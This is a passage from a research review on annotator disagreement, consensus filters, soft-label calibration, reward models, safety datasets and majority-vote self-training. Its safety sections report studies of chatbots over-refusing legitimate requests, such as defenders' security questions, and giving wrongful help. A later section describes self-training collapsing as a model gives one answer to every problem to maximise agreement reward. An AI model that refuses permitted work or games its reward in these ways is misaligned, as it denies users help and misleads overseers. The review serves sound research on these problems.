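| Method | Distance from vote shares | Gap closed |
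|---|---|---|
| Training on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Then temperature scaling with majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Or flexible rescaling with majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Or flexible rescaling with vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on vote shares, then flexible rescaling | 0.137 | 70% |

Retraining on vote shares added only three percentage points to what temperature scaling had achieved. The pattern partly held on two other datasets. On a dataset about irony, temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap, and retraining raised this to 67%. On a dataset about abusive messages to chatbots, the figures were 27% and 32%, so most of the gap remained even after retraining.

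Rescaling improved the predictions on average, but it didn't show which comments people would disagree about. The correlation between the model's confidence and human disagreement was about 0.12 before rescaling and 0.14 after. When Bisharat and colleagues ranked comments by the model's uncertainty, a disputed comment came above an undisputed one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Noise in a five-person vote lowers these figures, but they still give a builder little reason to rely on rescaled confidence to find disputed comments.

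Keeping split votes can cause the opposite error, leaving a model underconfident about clear cases. The models' predictions were furthest from the votes on unanimous comments, because a model trained on vote shares rarely predicts that everyone will agree.

### Training on soft labels

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect from soft labels in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They trained one set of classifiers on majority labels and another on vote shares, using the ChaosNLI sentence pairs, a set of texts rated for politeness, and 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures chosen to cover the full range of disagreement.

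They measured the match with the votes by KL divergence:

KL divergence = sum over labels of share × log(share / predicted probability).

It is zero when the predictions equal the vote shares, and it grows quickly when a model gives a low probability to a label that many people chose. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Data | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels |
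|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | about 7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H pictures | about 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels improved the match on all three datasets. They also raised accuracy on ChaosNLI but did not change it significantly on the other two. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but the results in its table come to 13%, 16% and 32%, an average of 20%.

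The classifiers' uncertainty also matched people's disagreement more closely. The correlation between the two rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the pictures. Bisharat and colleagues found no such gain from vote shares. Their five votes per comment may have been too few, although Singh and colleagues report a 24% stronger correlation on the politeness data with about seven votes per item.

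Singh and colleagues trained only a small network on top of fixed features from an existing model, so their results may not carry over to fine-tuning a whole language model. In Steele's experiments with LoRA, for instance, soft labels did not stop the penalty on disputed pairs from rising. Singh and colleagues also didn't rescale the classifiers trained on majority labels, and rescaling might have closed some of the gap without soft labels.

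None of these calibration experiments tests a unanimity filter. Singh and colleagues and Tao and colleagues merged votes into majority labels but did not remove any items because of disagreement. Bisharat and colleagues' main comparison excluded 1,757 comments that had no single most common rating, but it excluded them for every method. These studies therefore measure the step from 60% to 68% in the first table, not the step to 88%.

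### Reward models on disputed pairs

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, selected items by agreement. They used pairs of summaries of online posts, and several people had voted for the better summary in each pair. The vote was tied 11 to 11 for one pair and was 22 to 0 for another. The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest agreement, a mixture that matched the original data, and a random selection.

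The reward model trained on the mixture was the most accurate on 1,267 randomly chosen test pairs, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement data was clearly the worst. The table gives rank correlations between each model's scores and expert ratings of news article summaries.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
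| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a range of agreement is better than maximum agreement. However, the mixture and the random set contained similar levels of agreement, but their correlations for consistency were 0.35 and 0.69. So large a gap between such similar sets suggests that chance strongly affects the results. The table is good evidence against training only on the most disputed pairs, but it isn't enough to determine whether high agreement is worse than a mixture.

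The researchers then used each reward model to train a small summarizer. The mixture led to the highest overlap with reference summaries on all three measures, while the high-agreement set brought no improvement on two of them. The researchers suggest that high-agreement pairs often differ in obvious ways, so a reward model can learn superficial signs of quality from them. They didn't check whether the score gaps matched the vote shares, so the experiment doesn't test the predicted stretch.

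Overconfidence in reward models has causes besides filtering. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). They restored the high-disagreement pairs that the original release of HelpSteer2 had excluded, then trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every vote.

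Training on every vote made the models less confident, as the derivation predicts. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the average predicted chance that people would prefer the model's pick fell from 79% to 67%. But confidence fell for both disputed and agreed pairs, so the models still gave them similar score gaps.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by treating a small score gap as a sign of disagreement. They measured how often a model gave a disputed pair a smaller gap than an agreed one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

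| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response, majority labels | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| One score per response, every vote | 43.8% | 48.9% |
| Average and spread of scores, every vote | 61.5% | 58.2% |
| Share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 | not tested | 64.8% |

Two much larger public reward models, which also give one score per response, reached only 49.4% and 40.0% on MultiPref. The models in the last two rows predict how much people's opinions of a response vary. The one that predicts an average and a spread was as accurate as the ordinary models at picking the preferred response, with 66.4% on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2. Keeping split votes in preference data therefore seems to work better when the reward model can represent them, though even such a model detects disputed pairs only moderately well.

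In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in existing models. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four automatic judges matched the average human rating less closely on answers the raters disagreed about.

Jiang and colleagues suspect that the models were trained mainly on examples with high agreement, but they didn't test this by changing the training data. The way they chose the answers could also contribute. If disputed answers have similar average ratings, they are harder to rank correctly, however the model was trained.

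### Judges that predict a split vote

An automatic judge can state what share of people would prefer a response instead of naming a winner. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to do this by reinforcement learning. The judge states a probability that raters will prefer the second response, and a single vote then determines its reward:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − vote)^2.

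The vote is 1 if the rater preferred the second response and 0 otherwise. If 60% of raters prefer the second response, a judge that predicts 60% scores 0.76 on average. Predicting 88% would score 0.68, and predicting 100% would score 0.60. The judge therefore scores highest by predicting the true share, although it never receives more than one vote on a pair.

The researchers compared two ways of using 50,000 votes to train a judge. One judge learned by reinforcement from single votes on 50,000 pairs, while the other learned to match the vote shares on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. They tested both on 1,000 new pairs with ten votes each, and repeated the experiment with two small language models. Lower figures are better.

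| Method | Gemma-2-9B, squared error | Gemma-2-9B, calibration error | Qwen-2.5-7B, squared error | Qwen-2.5-7B, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge's output probabilities | 0.116 | 12.9% | 0.178 | 21.0% |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 8.3% | 0.117 | 15.3% |
| Ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs | 0.097 | 9.7% | 0.114 | 13.4% |
| One vote on each of 50,000 pairs | 0.076 | 8.8% | 0.089 | 10.2% |

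Training on single votes for many pairs gave the closest match to the vote shares. The two judges also differed in training method, so the variety of pairs may not explain all of the advantage. But the result is evidence against collecting several votes on each pair and then discarding the pairs with split votes, at least when the goal is to predict how people will vote. For Gemma, temperature scaling alone gave a slightly lower calibration error than any of the trained judges, so it is again the obvious method to try first.

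The votes in this experiment came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing a different persona each time, not from people. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs that three human experts had each labeled. The Gemma judge trained on single votes matched the experts' majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That comparison measures how often a judge picks the majority's choice, so it doesn't show whether the judge's stated probabilities match how people split.

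## Borderline requests and safety training

Safety training can leave a chatbot refusing requests it should answer (over-refusal) and answering requests it should refuse (wrongful help). Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) argue in *PluriHarms* that safety datasets contain too many extreme cases and too few from the middle ground, where they expect models to fail most. Consensus filters would worsen this shortage. In the imaginary pool of 1,000 items, requiring five unanimous votes cut the borderline share from 20% to 2.5%.

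### Where disputed requests drop out

People who build safety datasets generate requests, label them harmful or harmless, write responses and filter the results. Disputed requests can be lost at any of these stages.

Some dataset builders generate few borderline requests to begin with. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the training data for a family of guard models, which classify requests and replies by how safe they are. The Qwen team divided its safety policy into narrow topics, collected sample requests for each, and had language models write more. It also generated pairs of unambiguous requests with similar wording and opposite labels, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard wouldn't treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

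The Qwen team then labeled each item by having several of its models vote. A consensus filter would normally discard items with split votes at this step.

Dataset builders can also lose requests while writing responses. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted a model to refuse political manipulation but still answer ordinary political questions. They instructed the model to refuse each harmful request, and kept the request only if an automatic judge confirmed the refusal. With one attempt per request, this lost 8,009 requests, about 20% of the pool. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the loss to 79. The model had answered the lost requests even when told to refuse, so they may have been the most useful for training.

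*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 16,000 requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. One language model writes a request and another judges whether it is really unsafe. A pool of other models then tries to answer it, and the request is kept only if at least one of them refuses and a further judge finds it objectively benign. The method therefore favors requests that models wrongly refuse, but its last step should remove those whose harmfulness is debatable.

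*SQUARE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar choice, made deliberately. The team built a Korean dataset of sensitive questions with acceptable and unacceptable answers, and used a data map to find answers on which a classifier's predictions were unstable. Many of these answers had also divided the annotators. The team wanted new examples that would be hard for the classifier but not for people, so they gave a language model only answers on which all three annotators agreed as samples to imitate. Disputed answers could still enter the finished dataset, because a majority vote decided the labels.

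The Qwen team kept its disputed items. It split the training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. It then applied each pair of classifiers to the other half and labeled an item "controversial" if the two disagreed. This detects items near the classifiers' decision boundary, which may or may not be the items people disagree about.

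In a later stage of the same project, reinforcement learning, the team had a chatbot answer each harmful request eight times and dropped the request if all eight replies were safe or all eight were unsafe. The model learns by comparing better replies with worse ones, so it would have learned little from a request whose replies all earned the same score.

### Why clear cases leave the boundary open

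Suppose a training set contains only clear cases, in which every harmful request uses alarming words and no harmless request does. Two rules fit this data perfectly: refuse when the user intends harm, and refuse when the request contains alarming words. The rules differ only on harmless requests that use alarming words and harmful requests that don't, and the set contains neither.

| Request | Harmful intent | Alarming words | In the training set |
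|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a pipe bomb | yes | yes | yes |
| A recipe for lentil soup | no | no | yes |
| How to kill a child process in Linux | no | yes | no |
| A friendly letter to get an elderly neighbor's bank details | yes | no | no |

A model that learned the rule about words would refuse the Linux question and write the letter, so the same shortcut would cause both over-refusal and wrongful help. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of both faults, cites research that traces many safety failures to this kind of overgeneralization from wording or topic.

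As with the shortcuts in MNLI, careful human judges would keep both of the missing requests. The requests would be missing because the builder never generated them, unless the filter's judges were models that used the same shortcut.

Even a model that correctly identifies intent needs a threshold for how much risk is too much, and disputed requests help set it. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite safety prompts at eleven levels of harm, from 0 (benign) to 1 (plainly harmful), and 100 people rated 150 of the results. The raters disagreed more at levels from 0.4 to 0.8. If a filter removed everything in that range, the model's threshold could fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 and still fit all the remaining examples.

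Something other than harm would then determine where the threshold fell. The Qwen team saw this when it doubled the proportion of safe examples in its training data. The guard became more permissive and changed its verdict on some borderline test items from unsafe to safe. This shows that the threshold can move easily, but the team hadn't removed borderline items from the training data, so it doesn't show that filtering them out makes the problem worse.

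### Refusals by deployed models

OR-Bench, a comparison of 32 models cited in *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), found a rank correlation of 0.89 between a model's safety score and its rate of over-refusal. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which they wouldn't have to do if they drew the line accurately. The models seem to differ mainly in how readily they refuse, and much less in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This fits the prediction, but it would also fit if the two kinds of request were hard to tell apart whatever the training data.

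Cybersecurity is a good place to look for shortcuts, because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. They counted a response as a refusal if it declined outright, deflected the request, or gave advice too vague to use.

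| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Without words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 11.2% |
| With such words | 30.5% |
| With such words and a statement that the user has permission | 50.0% |

The models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as requests without them. The two groups also involved different tasks, so the words may not explain the whole gap. The models most often refused requests to strengthen a system's defenses (43.8%) and analyze malicious software (34.3%), and they never refused requests to read log files.

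Claiming to have permission made a refusal more likely, perhaps because attackers often claim the same. When the researchers reworded refused requests to remove such claims, the refusal rate for those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, since a model may not refuse the same request every time.

The shortcut seems to be broader than a list of words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the alarming words and statements of permission scored 0.57, while one that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.83. The models apparently refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning, and defenders' requests often resemble them.

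Whether a model should help in these cases is debatable. The researchers knew that every request came from an authorized defender, but the model's only evidence of this was the user's claim.

Pattison and colleagues generated 1,290 cases in which someone asks for help breaking a rule. Some of the rules were fair, while others were unjust, imposed without authority, unfairly applied or subject to a justified exception. One case concerned a journalist under an authoritarian censor. The researchers tested 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1.

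The models declined or deflected 75.4% of requests for help breaking a rule when breaking it was justified, and gave usable help with the other 24.6%. When the rule was fair, they gave usable help in 4.2% of cases. Even among justified requests that didn't call for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, they declined 59.6%. In more than half of the refusals, the model had discussed reasons why the rule might not deserve obedience, so failing to notice those reasons can't fully explain the refusals.

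Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the justified requests, the highest rate of any model, but it also helped with 33.5% of the requests to evade fair rules. A developer who simply made a model more willing to help would probably get a similar result.

This benchmark also has a consensus filter. An automatic judge rejected any case in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, so only obvious injustices remained. The results show that models mishandle many clear cases that resemble forbidden ones, but Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that refusals in contested cases are still unmeasured.

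*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) gives some evidence that a model can recognize harm and still not refuse. Three small open models, tested in 23 languages, refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of online text, such as English, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Yoruba. In the second group, the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the signal of harm was weaker and often failed to trigger a refusal.

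The researchers trained a classifier on this internal signal, adjusted it with a few examples from each language, and used it to steer the models toward or away from refusing. In the languages with little online text, this widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. An inability to tell the two kinds of request apart therefore doesn't explain all of the wrongful help. But the benchmark labels every request as either harmful or harmless, so the study doesn't show how the models handle requests when people disagree about whether they are harmful.

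### Training on cases near the boundary

Experiments that change the training data give better evidence of cause. López-Ávila and colleagues first trained the language model Qwen3-8B only on refusals of harmful political requests. Its refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 84.8% on such requests, and from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that mention alarming words or topics. The model had learned to refuse far more than political manipulation because its training data included no examples of requests it should answer.

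In a separate comparison, the researchers added about 5,000 harmless requests from near the boundary to the training data and tested the effect on 1,539 new pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request. A language model had produced the added requests by rewriting harmful political requests into harmless ones on the same subject.

| Errors on the new pairs | Without the added requests | With the added requests |
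|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 507 (32.9%) | 64 (4.2%) |
| Harmful requests not refused | 125 (8.1%) | 189 (12.3%) |

Total errors fell from 632 to 253, which is good evidence that examples near the boundary improve a model's judgment there. But the number of harmful requests that got past the model rose by half. The researchers had added only the harmless half of each pair, so part of what the model learned may have been to refuse less. The experiment also covers only one topic and one model, and the generator labeled the pairs, rather than human raters who disagreed.

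In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off. Their dataset has 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless ones that a guard model had flagged. They compared it with TRIDENT-Edge, which has 19,000 harmful requests and no harmless ones. The table gives averages over six safety tests and five over-refusal tests.

| Model and training data | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused |
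|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, TRIDENT-Edge | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1, mixed set of 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TRIDENT-Edge | 2.8% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, mixed set of 2,400 | 9.7% | 15.9% |

The mixed set greatly reduced over-refusal but led to more unsafe replies. It did better on the researchers' combined score, though a developer who worries more about harm could prefer the larger dataset. Gemini 3.0 Flash alone judged which flagged requests were actually harmless, so these are also clear cases by that model's standard.

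FalseReject has the most encouraging results. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. The general data was either ordinary chat examples or worked solutions from a reasoning model. Each FalseReject response separates the safe and unsafe readings of the request, answers the safe one in detail, and explains the concern about the other.

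| Model and training data | Harmless requests in FalseReject handled well | Harmless requests in OR-Bench handled well | Harmful requests in SORRY-Bench handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, chat data | 57.4% | 44.6% | 94.7% |
| The same, with FalseReject | 98.8% | 64.7% | 95.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, chat data | 65.5% | 53.3% | 91.8% |
| The same, with FalseReject | 99.2% | 77.5% | 94.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, reasoning data | 96.7% | 97.8% | 44.4% |
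| The same, with FalseReject | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% |

OR-Bench is a fairer test of over-refusal than FalseReject's own test, because other researchers wrote its requests. The gains in the OR-Bench column are smaller but still large for the models trained on chat data. The last two rows are more surprising, because the model trained on reasoning data helped with most harmful requests, and adding examples built around harmless requests nearly eliminated this behavior.

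However, the scoring favors this training. A cautious partial answer counts as a success on harmless requests, and also on harmful ones if it contains nothing dangerous. A model could therefore score 100% on both by giving every sensitive request the same kind of careful answer. That might be a good way to behave, but the score doesn't show that the model has learned which requests are harmful.

The Qwen team's experiment comes closest to testing disputed items. The team trained one guard on data with two labels and another on data that added the "controversial" label. The second guard can run in a strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe, or a lenient mode, which counts them as safe. The table gives F1 scores on four of the seven tests that use requests.

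| Test | Two labels | Three labels, strict mode | Three labels, lenient mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

The tests follow different policies, and the three-label guard has a strict and a permissive mode to match them. Choosing the better mode for each test after seeing the scores favors this guard, and adjusting the two-label guard's threshold might have produced some of the same gain. The experiment is good evidence for marking items near the boundary instead of forcing them into one of two labels. But both guards trained on those items, so it doesn't measure what happens when a filter removes them.

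None of these studies compared a model trained on data that included requests that had divided human raters with one trained on the same data without those requests. The claim that consensus filters cause over-refusal or wrongful help is therefore an inference. The experiments do support part of the argument, because they show that a model's behavior near the boundary depends heavily on whether its training data includes borderline cases. They also suggest that borderline cases with clear labels can provide much of the benefit, and a filter with competent judges would keep those cases.

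### What divides safety raters

A direct test would need many individual ratings of each request or conversation, which a few datasets publish. One of these, DICES, contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations and information about the raters. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), the raters disagreed substantially, and their demographic backgrounds helped predict the disagreement.

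Oesterling and colleagues used DICES to study what leads different people to call a conversation unsafe. Their method checks each text for 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and uses a rater's past labels to learn which concepts, alone or together, predict that person's "unsafe" labels. The study found that demographic groups differed consistently in which dangers they treated as most serious. The method needs no written explanations, so it would cost much less than the second round of annotation that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used. But it shows only which content is associated with a rater's labels, so someone would still have to decide whether a pattern reflects a value or a misunderstanding.

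The *PluriHarms* ratings suggest that raters' backgrounds explain only a small part of their disagreement. Li and colleagues found that raters who had seen more abuse online tended to rate requests as more harmful, while more educated raters tended to rate them as less harmful. Yet demographic and psychological traits accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. The content of the requests accounted for 27%. A builder who tried to preserve disagreement by recording only each rater's age, gender and politics would therefore miss most of it.

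More expertise doesn't necessarily settle these disputes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, board-certified psychiatrists judged AI responses about mental health and did not agree reliably. The paper attributes this to differences in their clinical frameworks and in their views of what a good response should do. Even if experts replaced crowd workers, then, a split vote would not necessarily indicate an error.

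### Written rules for gray areas

A developer who accepts all of this may still prefer a written rule to disputed examples. Raters' votes record what a particular group of people thought, but the developer is responsible for what its chatbot does. A rule can also be tailored to the product. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant could share a model but need different limits on political content. They regard the limit as a choice about values that should be open to scrutiny, and a written limit is easier to scrutinize.

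Developers' rules already allow for gray areas. The Qwen team's policy defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application, and lets each application handle it differently. The 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives an example, recounted by Pattison and colleagues, in which a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The question is reasonable from a shopkeeper, but the answer would be just as useful to a thief. Pattison and colleagues also observe that companies are moving from flat refusals toward graded answers that depend on context.

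Rules can't settle every case in advance, though. Oesterling and colleagues quote a principle from one published AI constitution, a list of values for a model to follow. Under this principle, the model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". People could apply that to the teacher's request for slurs and reach opposite answers. Making the principle more precise would mean choosing between their views, so they would disagree about how to clarify it too.

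A model may also fail to apply a clear rule. "Help defenders who have permission" sounds simple, but the models Campbell and colleagues tested refused more often when users said they had permission. Developers therefore need examples that show the model how a rule works in hard cases.

Disputed requests are useful even to a developer who ignores the vote shares, because they show which cases the rule doesn't settle. If a filter deletes requests with split votes without recording them, the developer loses the list of cases they still have to decide.

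### Disputed requests and disputed responses

Raters can disagree about whether a chatbot should help at all, or about whether a particular reply is acceptable. A request can be disputed even though it has a reply that nearly everyone would accept. Lee and colleagues' dataset includes the question of whether school meals should be free, which divides people politically. One acceptable reply is that the issue is important and needs further discussion. Other acceptable replies in the dataset give facts without taking a side, or express respect for different opinions.

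Annotators can also disagree about the reply to a reasonable question. In one example, the question was whether a government should spend more to stimulate the economy, and the reply argued that active spending is especially important in a downturn. One of the three annotators judged the reply "acceptable", one "not acceptable", and one chose "cannot decide".

It isn't clear whether disagreement is more common over requests or over replies. Lee and colleagues' annotators agreed less about replies than about questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.30 on whether a reply was acceptable and 0.45 on whether a question was sensitive. But the Qwen team compared the policies behind public safety tests and found that they differed more on requests. In its experiment, switching between the strict and lenient modes changed the score by an average of 8.2 points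 on requests and 2.7 on replies.

Lee and colleagues compared individual people, while the Qwen team compared the rules of different datasets. The Qwen team suggests that some dataset builders allow a borderline request because they expect the model to reply safely, whereas others want to block the request before the model sees it. Both kinds of builders could still agree about the reply.

Builders therefore need to record what their reviewers disagreed about. If five reviewers split over whether to answer the teacher's question about slurs, and the builder drops the question at the labeling stage, the builder never finds out whether the reviewers would agree on a reply. All five might approve one that explains the history of a few common slurs and how to discuss them in class, and the question and reply could then go into the training data with a unanimous vote.

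## Whether a majority answer is a sound training label

A math problem has one right answer, so a split vote on it doesn't reflect reasonable disagreement that should be preserved. But without an answer key, a developer may want to train a model on its own most frequent answer. Some teams that tried this got results close to those from training on true answers, while others got a model that gave the same answer to every question.

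### From filtered solutions to rewarded agreement

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, used self-consistency to produce training data. They had Google's PaLM model write 32 solutions to each training question, took the most frequent final answer as a pseudo-label, and fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached that answer.

One question asks for the total cost of a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees with a 20% tip. Two of three sampled solutions reach $108. The third leaves out the appetizer and gets $96, so the method drops it and trains on the other two.

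Training PaLM on its own majority answers raised the accuracy of a vote over its answers to grade-school math problems from 74.4% to 82.1%. Results also improved on reading comprehension and science questions. A single answer from the trained model was about as accurate as a vote over the original model's answers.

The method discards solutions that don't reach the top answer but keeps every question, even if the vote was split. Questions with split votes count for less, because a question whose top answer gets 30 of 32 votes adds 30 solutions to the training data, while one whose top answer gets 6 votes adds 6. Huang and colleagues found that wrong top answers tended to get few votes, so those answers added relatively few bad solutions.

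All of these labels came from the original model. In 2025, two teams instead repeated the vote throughout training, so that the labels could improve along with the model. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their algorithms are nearly the same:

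1. Take a batch of problems and sample many solutions to each from the current model.
2. Use the most frequent answer to each problem as its pseudo-label.
3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the model so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with the updated model.

Zuo and colleagues trained on each test's questions, without the answers, and then measured accuracy on the same questions. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small math model.

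| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition math | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC, easier competition math | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500, school and competition math | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On MATH-500, the model trained on majority answers did almost as well as one trained on the true answers. A smaller model improved by 45 points on the easiest of the five MATH-500 difficulty levels and by 17 on the hardest.

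The gain on AIME is surprising, because only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right at first. But Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were right. Suppose a model answers 25 twice and gives eight other answers once each, one of which is correct. The pseudo-label, 25, is wrong, but the seven other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0, so seven of the ten rewards are right.

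That explanation is incomplete. In this example, both rewards of 1 go to a wrong answer, and the correct solution gets no reward. Training on this problem alone would teach the model to answer 25, no matter how many of the rewards were right.

### Collapse into one answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained for longer, using a method they called SRT. They also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 16 problems per step and 32 solutions per problem, and tested it on competition problems that were not in the training data. They compared SRT with the same kind of training on true answers.

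On two training sets, one of them made up of old AIME problems, SRT matched the best accuracy reached by training on true answers. On DAPO, a larger and harder set, SRT at first improved accuracy just as quickly as true answers did. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three-quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every question.

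The collapsed model received more reward than it did before the collapse. If a model gives the same answer to every problem, its answers always match the majority, so it gets the highest possible score under this rule.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, tracked a collapse in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using 7,500 math problems. The model settled on the answer "1", which is correct for only 2.4% of the problems. Over the last 50 steps, its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward rose almost to the maximum.

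They explain this as a feedback loop. The model uses the same weights to write its final answer to every problem. If "1" happens to win the most votes in one batch, the update makes "1" slightly more likely on all problems, so it wins more votes in the next batch. Once every solution gives the same answer, no reward is above average, so the rewards can't reverse the shift. A penalty for drifting from the starting model does little to prevent this, because changing the few symbols of a final answer incurs a much smaller penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning.

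A similar loop can occur on a single problem. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a popular wrong answer increases its share of the next vote. It proposes checking solutions with an outside tool, which can change the winning answer.

Small training sets seem to be safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its solutions to each problem came to agree, but accuracy stayed high. They suspect that the model quickly settled on an answer to each problem and then had nothing more to learn from the rewards. In a large set, the model keeps encountering new problems on which it can gain reward by making its answers more uniform. This may be why Zuo and colleagues, who also trained on small test sets, had better results.

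Shafayat and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** They kept 1% of DAPO aside with its true answers, which was enough to find the point where accuracy peaked.
- **Freezing the labels.** They computed every majority answer once, with the starting model, and never updated it. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
- **Using easy problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the starting model's top answer had the largest share of votes. The model trained on these problems three times over without collapsing, and did about as well as one trained on true answers to the whole set.

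The last method is a consensus filter, and its success is good evidence that such filters can make self-training safer, even if the model might have learned something from the discarded problems.

Ye and colleagues instead blocked the updates from acting directly on the final answer, so the model could gain reward only by changing its reasoning. They also based the reward on each answer's share of the vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, this method averaged 43.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for ordinary majority rewards and 43.9% for rewards based on true answers. The majority-reward figure is from the best point in training, before any collapse. The new method's stability supports their account of the feedback loop.

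### Why scattered errors cancel out

A majority vote over 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems before TTRL and 85.2% afterwards. Greater consistency on each problem can't explain these early gains by itself, because wrong majorities would stay wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the model corrects them with what it learns from other problems.

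Each update combines the changes computed from all the problems in a batch and applies them to the same shared weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. One batch included 76 problems with a wrong majority answer. To a close approximation, the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

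A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself. What matters is whether the effects of many wrong labels add up. Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority answers with the update that true answers would give:

majority update = (1 − β) × true update + misdirection.

The shrinkage, β, is the share of the true update that is lost, which slows learning. The misdirection is the part of the majority update perpendicular to the true update, and it makes the model learn something else.

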